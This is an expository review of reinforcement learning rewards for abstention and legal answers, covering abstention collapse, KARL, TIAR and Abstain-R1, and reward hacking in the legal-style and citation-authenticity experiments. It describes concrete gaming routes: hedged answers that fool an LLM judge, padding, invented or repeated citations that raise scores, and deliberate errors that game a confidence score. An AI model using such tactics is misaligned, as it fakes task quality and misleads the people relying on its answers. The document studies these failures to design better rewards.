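The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions, one of the question sets. The last column applies the scores 1, 0 and −1 to the percentages in each row. KARL is the researchers' method, which rewards abstention only if the model seems unable to answer.

| Model and reward | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average score |
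|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +0.13 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +0.23 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −0.22 |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −0.26 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +0.07 |
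| KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +0.02 |

The penalty worked fairly well for Llama, reducing wrong answers by 44 percentage points and right answers by only 4. Qwen lost almost half of its right answers and declined 83% of the questions, yet its average score rose from −0.22 to +0.07. That is higher than the score of the KARL version, which got more than twice as many questions right, so a developer who looked only at the average score would choose the model that declines most questions.

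Gao and colleagues also found that when an LLM judge alone sorted answers into right, wrong and abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous answers that neither clearly addressed the question nor clearly declined to. The judge could count such an answer as right if it contained the reference answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for errors. The researchers now search for phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining answers to the judge. A legal model might easily learn to answer ambiguously, since cautious legal writing already contains sentences like "A permit may be necessary, although this could depend on the circumstances."

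### Predicting the collapse from the payments

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a broader family of rewards, in which one response earns a guaranteed payment and the other pays only if it passes a check. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a computer program has a bug. The verdict "correct" always earns the guaranteed payment, because tests can't prove that a program is free of bugs. The verdict "buggy" earns a payment only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. Their basic condition for the model to keep making checkable attempts is

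p · r / b > 1

Here b is the guaranteed reward for declining, r is the reward for an attempt that passes the check, and p is the share of the model's attempts that pass before reinforcement learning. If the ratio is below 1, declining earns more on average than attempting an answer, and training should push the model towards declining.

Abstention fits this pattern if we add λ to every score, so that a right answer earns 1 + λ, an abstention λ and a wrong answer 0. This doesn't affect training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. With r = 1 + λ and b = λ, the condition becomes p > λ / (1 + λ), which is Chow's rule again, except that p is now the model's average success rate over the whole set of questions. The condition therefore predicts whether the model will keep answering at all. In the example of the ten dog questions, the ratio pr / b is 0.6 × 4 / 3 = 0.8, which is below 1, so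 the condition fails.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right, so the ratio equals 1 at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at penalties above and below that value. Before training, the model declined 2% of a separate set of test problems.

| Penalty as a multiple of the threshold | λ | Runs | Test problems declined after training |
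|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 2.9 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 2 | 99% or more |

At four times the threshold penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It was able to solve these problems, and Chow's rule favours answering a problem that the model almost always gets right. The collapse therefore came from the reward's effect on the model's general tendency to answer, rather than from inability or caution about individual problems.

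The run at 1.25 times the threshold kept answering, contrary to the prediction based on the ratio. Its accuracy when it answered rose above 75% within 40 steps, which was enough to make answering worthwhile at that penalty. The race in the paper's title is between two effects of training. Attempts become rarer as training favours the guaranteed reward for declining, but the remaining attempts may improve quickly enough to reverse the trend. At four times the threshold, the model needed to be right 90% of the time, but it reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering.

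Recovery depends on a reward that increases as the model's attempts improve. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this with logic puzzles by comparing a real checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. With the ratio at 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered and all four with the lottery collapsed. A legal reward given for any answer with a plausible layout, whether or not it applies the statute correctly, would have the same weakness as the lottery.

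Before training, the researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of logic puzzle apart. After the collapse, the same classifier still ranked a random pair, one puzzle of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models still contained the information needed for an honest answer but no longer used it in their verdicts.

Across seven setups, no run with a starting ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The evidence is limited, because many settings had only one run and the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters. The experiments also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and dividing by it moves the threshold.

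### Why the KL penalty may not prevent it

The KL penalty for drifting from the original model should stop a model that used to answer most questions from falling silent. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may fail to do so. They describe the model's choice by a number v, where σ(v) is the probability that it answers. For a question with a chance p of a right answer, training changes v in proportion to

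σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · [p(1 + λ) − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the bracket is the average score from answering. The second is the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting value v₀, with strength β. The factor in front multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000. As the model answers less often, both the reward's influence and the pull that should restore its answers weaken.

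The hard questions can cause a general collapse because a model uses largely the same parameters for all questions. If each question had its own v, v would rise for the easy dog questions and fall only for the hard ones. If all ten share one v, each hard question pushes it down by 1.4 and each easy one pushes it up by only 0.2, before multiplying by the common factor, so the hard questions also reduce the model's willingness to answer the easy ones.

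The main theorem has three central assumptions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on a signal that all questions share and that can't grow without limit.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

Under these and some further technical conditions, the model drifts towards declining everything. Its average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. On a developer's chart, this looks like steady improvement. The model sometimes starts answering again, but this can take exponentially long.

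The theorem doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, so Che and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mix of easy and hard general-knowledge questions and made it begin each response with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing. They tested it on 500 easy questions that it had not seen in training. In all three runs, its median probability of answering one fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

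A repeat of the training removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, which suggests that the penalty on hard questions caused the collapse. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then began answering again.

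Once abstentions are common, standard GRPO can also cancel the effect of λ. If a group holds seven abstentions and one answer, the answer gets an advantage A of about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Right and wrong answers then count equally, as if the penalty were 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. A developer who sets λ = 3 so that the model answers only above 75% confidence may encourage answers that have a 60% chance of being right. The same method can therefore produce too many abstentions early in training and too many guesses later.

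*TruthRL* (2025), which scores a correct answer 1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −1, reduced wrong answers without making the model decline excessively. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more than declining on average. The results of Gao and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Before training, their two models were right on 41% and 34% of the questions they answered, so answering every question lost points on average, and both models began declining far more often.

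### Making the payment depend on the question

Several teams have tried to reward abstention only where it is useful. KARL bases its rewards on the group of eight answers to each question. If at least one is right, the question counts as answerable, so a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention loses 1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1.

This rule alone would still push the model towards abstention early in training, when many groups contain no right answer. In the first stage, KARL therefore uses a simpler reward for half of the questions, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A group with only wrong answers and abstentions then has no effect on the model, because all its scores are equal. The second stage uses the full rule for every question.

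Both stages mattered. With the full rule from the start, Llama got 36.0% of the questions right and declined 50.0%, compared with 42.7% and 40.6% for the two-stage version. When the first stage used only the simpler reward, the model stopped declining and never started again, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model no longer produces. Training on easy questions also made the model almost stop declining. It declined 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

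The estimate of what the model can answer is also rough. A model that gets a question right one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and all attempts in a group of four 66% of the time. With groups of four, right answers dropped to 32.2% and abstentions rose to 56.8%.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use a sliding scale. They start with the scores 1, 0 and −1, calculate A as usual, and then add an adjustment to the A of each abstention:

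s · (1 − 2p̂)

Here p̂ is the share of the group's attempts that are right, excluding abstentions, and s is the strength of the adjustment, normally 1. With s = 1, the adjustment is −1 if every attempt is right, 0 if half are right, and +1 if all are wrong.

The researchers first tried changing the reward itself, but this also changed the A of the other answers. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, a higher reward for abstaining raises the mean and spread of the rewards, and the right answer's A falls from about 2.3 to 1.9. This version lowered average accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31% and raised the abstention F1 from 72.45 to 72.60. The abstention F1 uses the same formula as the citation F1, but counts abstentions on questions that a model should decline. Adding the adjustment after A is calculated leaves the A of right and wrong answers unchanged.

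The gains from TIAR are small. Of the strengths tested, s = 1 gave the best average F1, 71.9, but its accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% with no adjustment. Its F1 was better than the unadjusted reward's on 17 of 31 datasets. A strength of 0.3 made both measures collapse, but 0.5 and 1 did not. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of this pattern. TIAR also doesn't remove the abstention trap. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, it raises the abstention's A from 2.6 to 3.6.

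*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) bases the reward on whether the question has an answer. For a question with no answer, such as one that asks for the value of x² + y without saying what y is, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a verifier confirms that it has named what is missing. For an answerable question, it earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". A correct format earns an extra point in every case.

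The bonus for naming the missing fact makes abstaining worthwhile more often. Suppose a model isn't sure whether a question is answerable, and has a 50% chance of getting it right if it is answerable. A bare "I don't know" earns more on average than an attempt only if the question has a more than 83% chance of being unanswerable. If the model can name the missing fact whenever there is one, that threshold drops to 60%. Abstaining on every question loses a point on each answerable one, and about 70% of the questions in the reinforcement learning data were answerable.

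Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model was much better than its starting model at declining unanswerable questions and explaining them, and still performed well on answerable ones. They used a small, strict verifier during training, partly to reduce reward hacking, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for evaluation. Using a different model for evaluation makes it less likely that the measured gain comes only from exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

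Che and colleagues propose a more radical change, which is to remove abstention from training. Their model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer decides afterwards how low c has to be before the system withholds the answer. The training score is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on being right. The weight is essential because a score for honest confidence alone is easy to game. With α = 0, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 earns 0.76 on average. It could earn a full 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 and the deliberate error still earns 1.

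In three runs with this score, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether the method would work with confidence the model states in words. The score also assumes that a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. Che and colleagues warn that an LLM judge that gives credit for hedged answers would make the score less effective, which is a serious limitation for legal answers.

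Another option is to change the rewards during training. On the harder of their two sets of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers that passed the check, until the model's success rate rose from 66% to 77%, and then introduced the guaranteed reward. In three runs, the model gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles throughout. Models trained with the guaranteed reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and none ended above 47%. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for errors and raise it as accuracy improves, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this. Their review of related work lists *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) among studies that vary the penalty or measure refusals. It also mentions AWA-RL (2026), a method for search agents that adapts the abstention reward during training.

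### Settled and unsettled law

Most of these methods treat abstention as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. In law, a model may also decline because the statute leaves the question open, and a reward based only on the model's success rate can fail to distinguish these two reasons.

In the case of the tenant who minds a dog for 13 hours on each of two days, the training data might give "no permit needed" as the reference answer. A model that guesses at random between the two readings would then have a 99.6% chance of matching the reference at least once in eight attempts. KARL would therefore treat the question as answerable and deduct a point for abstaining, even though abstention is warranted. About half of the attempts would usually match the reference, so TIAR would make little adjustment.

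In the stray example, the error goes the other way. If all eight attempts are wrong, KARL rewards the model for abstaining, even though subsection 4 settles the question. A model that doesn't understand the exception could honestly say "I can't work this out", but "The section does not settle this" would be a false statement about the law. If both responses earn the same reward, the model has no incentive to distinguish them.

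A legal reward therefore needs labels that show whether the statute and the stated facts settle each question and, if not, what they leave open. The answerability data that Franzone and colleagues collected for their reward models is a step toward such labels. Abstain-R1 suggests how to use them. In the example of the two-day visit, the model would get a small reward for declining and a larger one for explaining that the text doesn't specify whether the 24 hours must be continuous.

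Labels don't remove the need to balance the two kinds of question. The bug-finding task is similar, because the verdict "correct" is right for half of the programs and earns the guaranteed reward on all of them. In law, "the section does not settle this" could also earn a guaranteed reward if the answer were rewarded without being checked against a label. The table shows what happened when Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with different reward ratios.

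| Training | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% |
| p · r / b = 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| p · r / b = 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| p · r / b = 2 | 74% | 79% |
| p · r / b = 3 | 93% | 45% |
| p · r / b = 1.25, buggy programs only | 100% | 0% |

When the guaranteed reward was relatively high, the model called every program correct. When the reward for finding bugs was high, it called more than half of the correct programs buggy. Each setting had one run, which lasted 30 steps for the setting with only buggy programs and 100 steps for the others. If legal training works similarly, large rewards for definite answers would lead a model to give them on unsettled questions too, and training only on settled questions could teach it never to abstain, even when it should.

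Lawyers may also disagree about the labels. One might say that the continuous reading of "more than 24 hours" is plainly correct, while another might consider the question open until a court decides it. They may disagree partly because "settled" can mean either that no reasonable argument exists for the other reading or that a court would probably reject it. A later ruling could make an old label wrong.

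Disagreement of this kind can make a vague abstention the best choice again. Suppose that 70% of lawyers would call the two-day visit unsettled, and that one lawyer, chosen at random, supplies the label. A response scores 1 if it matches the label, −3 if it doesn't, and 0 if it says only "Please consult a lawyer." A model that explains why the statute leaves the question open earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average. A definite answer earns at most 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. The vague response earns 0, more than either. With a penalty of 1, the careful explanation would earn +0.4 and beat the vague response, but the model would also lose less for a wrong guess on settled questions.

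## An experiment that rewarded legal style

In the experiments on abstention, models stopped answering because they lost points for wrong answers. Sahoo and Shenk trained a legal model with a reward that ignored its answers, and that model also mostly stopped answering. The 2026 *AI for Law Workshop* at ICML, a major machine learning conference, accepted their paper. Its title plays on *Better Call Saul*, a television series about a slippery lawyer named Saul Goodman. The researchers call their result the "Saul Goodman effect", meaning that the model sounded more like a lawyer while committing to less.

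### The reward and the test

The questions came from LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. Sahoo and Shenk chose 16 tasks with yes-or-no answers, on subjects such as hearsay, telemarketing rules, consumer contracts and the jurisdiction of US federal courts. Only some of these tasks resemble applying a statute. LegalBench's *Task organization* has a category for working out the legal outcome of a set of facts, but other categories test different skills. In the *overruling* task, for example, the model only has to decide whether one sentence from a judicial opinion overrules an earlier case.

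The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 476 questions, using eight responses per question. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The instructions told the model to end every response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". A response could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The reward was

r = 1.0 · z_citations + 0.7 · z_jargon + 0.3 · z_length, with z = (x − μ) / σ

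Here x is the number of citations, legal jargon terms or words in the response, μ is the average before training (0.25 citations, 0.29 jargon terms and 108 words), and σ is the standard deviation of the counts. Each z stays between −3 and 3, so the highest possible reward is 6. The reward does not depend on whether the response contains an answer or whether that answer is right.

The faithful answer about the friend's dog has 27 words, no citations and no jargon. The change in length that the paper reports implies a standard deviation of about 47 words. The answer would therefore lose about 0.5 for its length and a little more for its lack of citations and jargon. A 190-word essay on the history of dog permits would gain about 0.5 for its length, even if it never mentioned the tenant.

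### What training changed

The researchers tested the model on 320 new questions, 20 from each task.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of answers given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
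| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The number of correct answers fell from 160 to 23, almost entirely because the number of answers fell from 288 to 35. Accuracy dropped on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine of them. Meanwhile, the average reward during training rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Three-quarters of the way through training, the measured drift was about 0.007, so with β set to 0.02 the penalty was only about 0.0001.

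Accuracy on answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, which Sahoo and Shenk take as a sign that the model could still reason about law. They call this evidence suggestive because it rests on 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. Part of the rise came from the mix of questions. Eighteen of the 35 answers were on the consumer contract and overruling tasks, where the model was already more accurate than average. If its accuracy on each task had stayed the same, it would have got about 20 or 21 of the 35 right, and it actually got 23. The model probably didn't get much worse at answering, but there is little reason to think it got better.

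The experiment used one model, one random seed and one set of weights, so it is unclear how much the numbers would change in another run. The researchers also designed the reward to be easy to game. The result shows that a reward for legal style can ruin a model's usefulness within about three hours of training, but it can't show how often this happens with rewards that developers would choose.

### Withheld answers or missing space

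The 256-token limit is a simpler explanation for the missing answers than strategic abstention, which is how the paper describes them. By a common rule of thumb, 256 tokens hold about 190 words of English, and the trained model's responses averaged 193 words, so many of them probably ran into the limit. Because the answer had to come last, the limit would have cut it off even if the model was about to give it.

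The reward encouraged the model to write past this point. With a σ of about 47 words, the reward for length keeps rising until about 250 words, which is longer than most responses could be. A model trained this way could lose its answers by becoming wordier, without learning anything about the value of commitment.

One of the paper's examples fits either explanation. Before training, the model answered a question about a consumer contract with just "Answer: Yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words about the contract's severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if one part is invalid. The response contained no citations, no jargon terms and no answer. The length limit may have cut it off before it reached an answer, or the model may have learned to leave the answer out. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help show which happened. If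 the answers came back, the limit had been cutting them off. Responses that ended on their own without an answer would support the researchers' explanation.

The differences between tasks are inconclusive. The trained model still answered 45% of the consumer contract questions, and Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the legal language already in those prompts made leaving out the answer less rewarding. But the reward counts only the words in the response, so it is unclear how the prompt would have this effect. The model also answered 45% of the overruling questions, which each contain a single sentence to classify.

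Whatever the cause of a missing answer line, abstention was never warranted, because every test question had a correct yes-or-no answer. The example about severability explains a clause and stops, which is closer to recitation than to a claim that the contract is unclear. The scoring program recorded refusals, recitations and unfinished arguments alike as having no answer.

The result counts as reward hacking under either explanation, because the proxy reward rose while the share of useful responses fell. If the limit caused the drop, raising it might let the trained model answer almost as often as before training, and the remaining harm would be padding and bad citations. If the model learned to withhold answers, raising the limit wouldn't make it answer more often.

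### What the proof establishes

Sahoo and Shenk also argue mathematically, in Proposition 3.2, that never answering is the best policy under their reward. They assume that the model can write text of the same length, with as many citations and as much jargon, whether or not it gives an answer. Under this assumption, a model that never answers gets at least as much reward as any other model whose responses have the same average features.

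But the formula gives the same reward to two responses with the same features, so the proof establishes only a tie. A model that always ends its essays with "Answer: Yes" earns the same reward as one that never answers. It may even earn slightly more, because the paper counts "Answer: Yes" as two words in the contract example, and the reward increases with word count.

According to the proposition, never answering is also strictly better than a policy that sometimes gives short answers. That is true if the short answers have fewer rewarded features, but the advantage comes from length and style. A model that always answers at the end of a long essay would beat the same policy for the same reason. To support the claim, the paper compares the average response of 193 words with a one-word answer. It would be more relevant to compare the lengths of the trained model's responses with and without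 answers.

The token limit could turn the tie into a preference. The model has to finish its essay early enough to fit in an answer, and it may stop earlier than it needs to. Suppose four of the eight responses to a question stop at 180 words with an answer, while the other four run to 190 words and are cut off before the answer. If the responses are otherwise equal, the longer ones earn about 0.06 more. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the longer responses get an A of +1 and the shorter ones get −1. In practice, differences in citations and jargon would often hide such a small gap, but over thousands of responses it could push the model towards running out of tokens before it answers.

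The starting model's habits could have a similar effect. If its short responses usually contain an answer and its long ones often don't, rewarding length also makes answers rarer. Neither mechanism requires the reward to favour non-answers directly, and both depend on details the proposition leaves out.

### Checking the citations

The trained model wrote roughly 195 citations in the 320 test responses, about ten times as many as before. In the conference abstract, Sahoo and Shenk report that 89.3% of them were "structurally implausible hallucinations". A program judged each citation by its form, without looking up any cases. It accepted a citation to a law report if the report was on a list of 13 US sources, the volume number was at most 600, the page number was at most 9,999 and the year was between 1789 and 2025. It accepted a bare case name if each party's name had at least three letters.

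Under these rules, the program rejects many real citations, because the second and third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes decisions of the US courts of appeals, each run to 999 volumes. It also accepts "Bowers v. Hardy", which the researchers identified by hand as a corrupted version of *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 Supreme Court case.

The 89.3% figure may also depend on how the researchers treated responses without citations. Responses averaged 0.61 citations each, so at least 39% had none. If the researchers gave these responses a plausibility of zero and included them in the average, they counted missing citations as implausible ones. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how many citations the model invented.

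The most frequent citation, "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times, may be another supposed hallucination that refers to a real case. In *Boxx v. Long Warrior*, the appeal court's opinion, by Judge Tashima (2001), describes a truck accident on the Crow Reservation that injured Heather Long Warrior. The citations printed in the paper have one word on each side of the "v.", so the program that extracted them may have dropped the rest of the name. This could also explain "Shoe v. Washington", which the researchers treat as a corruption of *International Shoe v. Washington*, but not "Bowers v. Hardy". At least some of the names were probably wrong, but only a search of a legal database could show how many.

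### Measures that should have raised the alarm

To detect the problem, the researchers designed a Confidence Theater Score, meant to measure how lawyerly a response looks:

CTS = σ(0.40 · z_citations + 0.35 · z_jargon + 0.25 · z_length)

σ is the function from the reward-model formula, not the standard deviation, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The average score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training. By then, nearly all responses scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a measure of reward hacking should not use the same features as the reward. Their score uses the same three features as the reward, with different weights, so training that raised the reward was almost certain to raise the score too.

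The rise was still a useful warning about the model as a whole, although the numbers are hard to interpret. If each z stays between −3 and 3, as in the reward, the formula can't give a value above 0.953. The reported average was 0.98, so the researchers must have scaled the features differently when they calculated it.

Two other measures compare the reward with the correctness of the answers. The first is the correlation between them over the latest 128 responses, which ended at −0.02. The paper describes this as a slight tendency for better-rewarded responses to be less correct, but with so few responses, chance could easily produce a correlation that small. The correlation stayed close to zero throughout training, so the reward had little to do with correctness from the beginning.

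The second measure, the Regret Gap, is the increase in reward minus the increase that the change in correctness would explain. It reached about 1.1 by the end of training. To calculate it, the researchers assumed that reward and correctness moved together during the first tenth of training, which the near-zero correlation contradicts. Both measures also require the correct answers, and a developer who has those can simply track accuracy. Accuracy was 50%, 44% and 33% at three checkpoints during training, which was already a clear warning. The share of responses with an answer line is even easier to monitor because it doesn't require correct answers.

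### Repairing the reward

Sahoo and Shenk propose three changes but didn't train a model with any of them. The first adds w points for a right answer, subtracts w for a wrong one and gives 0 for none. The second deducts points when the answer is missing, and they estimate that 0.5 would be enough. The table shows roughly what each change would do. For a long response, it uses 1.7, the average reward at the end of training. The two-word answers get −0.7, which is the effect of their length alone.

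| Response | Original reward | Correctness term, w = 1 | Missing-answer penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no answer | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Long, right answer | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Long, wrong answer | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Two words, right answer | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Two words, wrong answer | −0.7 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

According to these estimates, a short right answer would still score 1.4 points less than a long non-answer at a correctness weight (w) of 1, although the paper suggests that this weight would make the two competitive. w would have to be about 2.4 to close the gap, assuming the model knows the answer. If it is right only 55.6% of the time, answering earns an average of 0.11w, and w would have to be more than 20.

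A small weight on the correctness term could still lead the model to add an answer to a long response, provided that it is right more than half the time. That is the break-even accuracy for a penalty of 1, and the model was below it on some tasks. On a task about a clause in loan agreements, it answered 19 of the 20 questions before training and got four right. At that accuracy, the correctness term would favor not answering, at least until the model improved.

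The penalty of 0.5 is probably large enough to bring back the answer line. It equals the reward for about 78 words of length, so a model could finish well before the token limit and still gain reward overall. Dropping a citation to make room might lower the score by more than 0.5, but the model could cut other words instead. The penalty is too small to make a two-word answer score higher than a long non-answer, which would take about 2.4 points. It also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model could avoid it by ending every essay with "Answer: Yes".

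The penalty would also work better if applied from the start of training, when 90% of responses gave an answer. With GRPO, a deduction has no effect if all eight responses to a question receive it. After training, only 10.9% of responses gave an answer, so about 40% of groups would contain none. For questions that a statute leaves open, the developer would need to allow a third ending, such as "Answer: Not settled". Otherwise, the penalty would punish the model for rightly declining to answer.

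Another option is to put the answer first, where the token limit can't cut it off. But the model would then have to answer before working through the facts, and the rest of the response might only defend its first guess. A developer could avoid this by keeping the answer last, raising the limit and no longer rewarding length. The correctness term and the penalty both leave the reward for length in place, so the highest-scoring response would still be padded.

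The third proposal is to count only citations that pass the plausibility check, and to look up the most frequent ones in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The check alone would still reward "Bowers v. Hardy", and a model could learn to invent volume and page numbers within the accepted ranges. Looking up every citation before awarding points would remove the reward for invented cases but would not stop misapplied citations, such as *Boxx v. Long Warrior* in an answer about a consumer contract.

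## Experiments that rewarded citations, quotations and rubric points

Sahoo and Shenk's reward counted citations without checking that the cited cases existed, and they suggested looking citations up before awarding points. Hu and colleagues trained a legal model with a reward that included this check. A careful developer might well choose such a reward, unlike the reward for legal style. The model's reward rose sharply, but mostly because it cited the same genuine provisions repeatedly, and its choice of provisions hardly improved.

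### Checking citations against the statute book

Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reasoning about Chinese cases and then trained it with GRPO. Their statute-authenticity reward scores the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer:

1. A program or a language model extracts each citation, with the statute's name, the article number and the quoted content.
2. An embedding model compares the quoted content with every provision in a database and picks the closest match.
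3. A rule-based check counts the citation as genuine if the quoted words occur in the official text of that provision, the number is right and the name is one that the provision goes by.
4. The reward is the number of genuine citations divided by the number of all citations. Reasoning without any citations scores 0.

The third step checks wording but not meaning. On the dog statute, an accurate paraphrase of subsection 2 would fail because its words don't occur in the official text. "A tenant may not keep a dog", quoted as subsection 1, would pass, although it omits "without a permit" and so turns a permit rule into a ban. Reasoning that explained the 24-hour rule correctly without citing a subsection would score 0.

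To test whether a model would game this reward, the researchers compared three models on the same subset of ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese criminal, civil and administrative cases. The first had only the fine-tuning. The second had further GRPO training with the authenticity reward always on, alongside the primary rewards, which measure performance on the legal tasks. The third used the same rewards with LABPO, the researchers' remedy, which can switch the authenticity reward off.

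| Training | Provision score | Authenticity reward | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| GRPO, reward always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| LABPO | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, the authenticity score rose by 0.392 and the provision score by 0.002. The provision score, labelled "statutory provision application" in the benchmark, is an F1 score that compares the provisions in the model's answer with the correct set. It doesn't measure how well the answer applies them to the facts. The experiment therefore shows that the model got no better at choosing provisions, but not whether it got better or worse at applying them.

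This meets the test for reward hacking, since the proxy reward rose after training while the quality it stands for stayed the same. Hu and colleagues don't give the size of the subset or the variation between runs. They also didn't include a run with only the primary rewards, which might themselves have increased the number of citations. But the LABPO run kept the same primary rewards and ended with only 4.27 citations per answer, so the constant authenticity reward is the most likely cause of the other model's 12.46 citations per answer.

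### How repetition raises the score

Suppose a model's reasoning cites two genuine provisions and one false one, for a reward of 2/3, or 0.67. If the model repeats one of the genuine citations nine times, 11 of the 12 citations are genuine and the reward is 0.92. The false citation is still there, and the model has found no new law. With f false citations among n, the reward is

1 − f / n

so any extra genuine citation dilutes the false ones.

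Deleting the false citation would raise the reward further, to 1, but the model would have to know which citation is false. It doesn't need to know this to repeat a provision it knows well, which may be why training favoured repetition.

The averages in the table fit this explanation. Before GRPO, about 1.5 of the 3.18 citations per answer were false. If that number had stayed the same while the total rose to 12.46, the reward would have reached about 0.88, so dilution alone could account for most of the rise to 0.93. The rest suggests that the model also made fewer false citations, down to about 0.8 per answer. These figures are rough, because averaging each answer's share can give a different result from dividing the averages. Dividing the citations per answer by the mentions per provision gives about 2.6 both before and after GRPO, as one would expect if the model kept citing the same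 few provisions but mentioned each one more often.

Each repetition adds less than the one before. In the example with one false citation, the first repetition raises the reward from 0.67 to 0.75 and the ninth raises it from 0.91 to 0.92. GRPO can still reinforce the small gains, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies them.

Counting each provision only once would be an easy way to stop repetition from raising the reward, but the model could still dilute a false citation by quoting other real provisions. If an answer contained two genuine subsections and one false citation, adding the other two subsections of the dog statute would raise the reward from 0.67 to 0.80. A real legal code offers far more provisions to quote. Hu and colleagues' training data for statutory law includes 35,010 distinct provisions.

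The authenticity check ignores relevance, so an exact quotation of subsection 3 would earn the full reward of 1 in the case of the friend's dog. Hu and colleagues counted all citations and the repeated mentions of correct, relevant provisions, but they didn't separately count genuine citations of irrelevant provisions. The provision score might not reveal such citations either. If it depends only on the final answer, the model could fill its reasoning with irrelevant law and still list the right provisions at the end.

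The citation F1 that Akarajaradwong and colleagues used would penalise irrelevant provisions, but it requires a list of the correct provisions for every question. Despite its weakness, the authenticity reward is attractive because it needs only a database of statutes, so a developer can apply it to unlabelled questions.

### Switching a reward off when it stops helping

LABPO treats the authenticity reward as an auxiliary reward, which may be useful for only part of training. The full method has six auxiliary rewards, for layout, data format, citation format, formal style, authenticity, and consistency between the cited statutes and the conclusion. Only one is active at a time, while the primary rewards stay on throughout.

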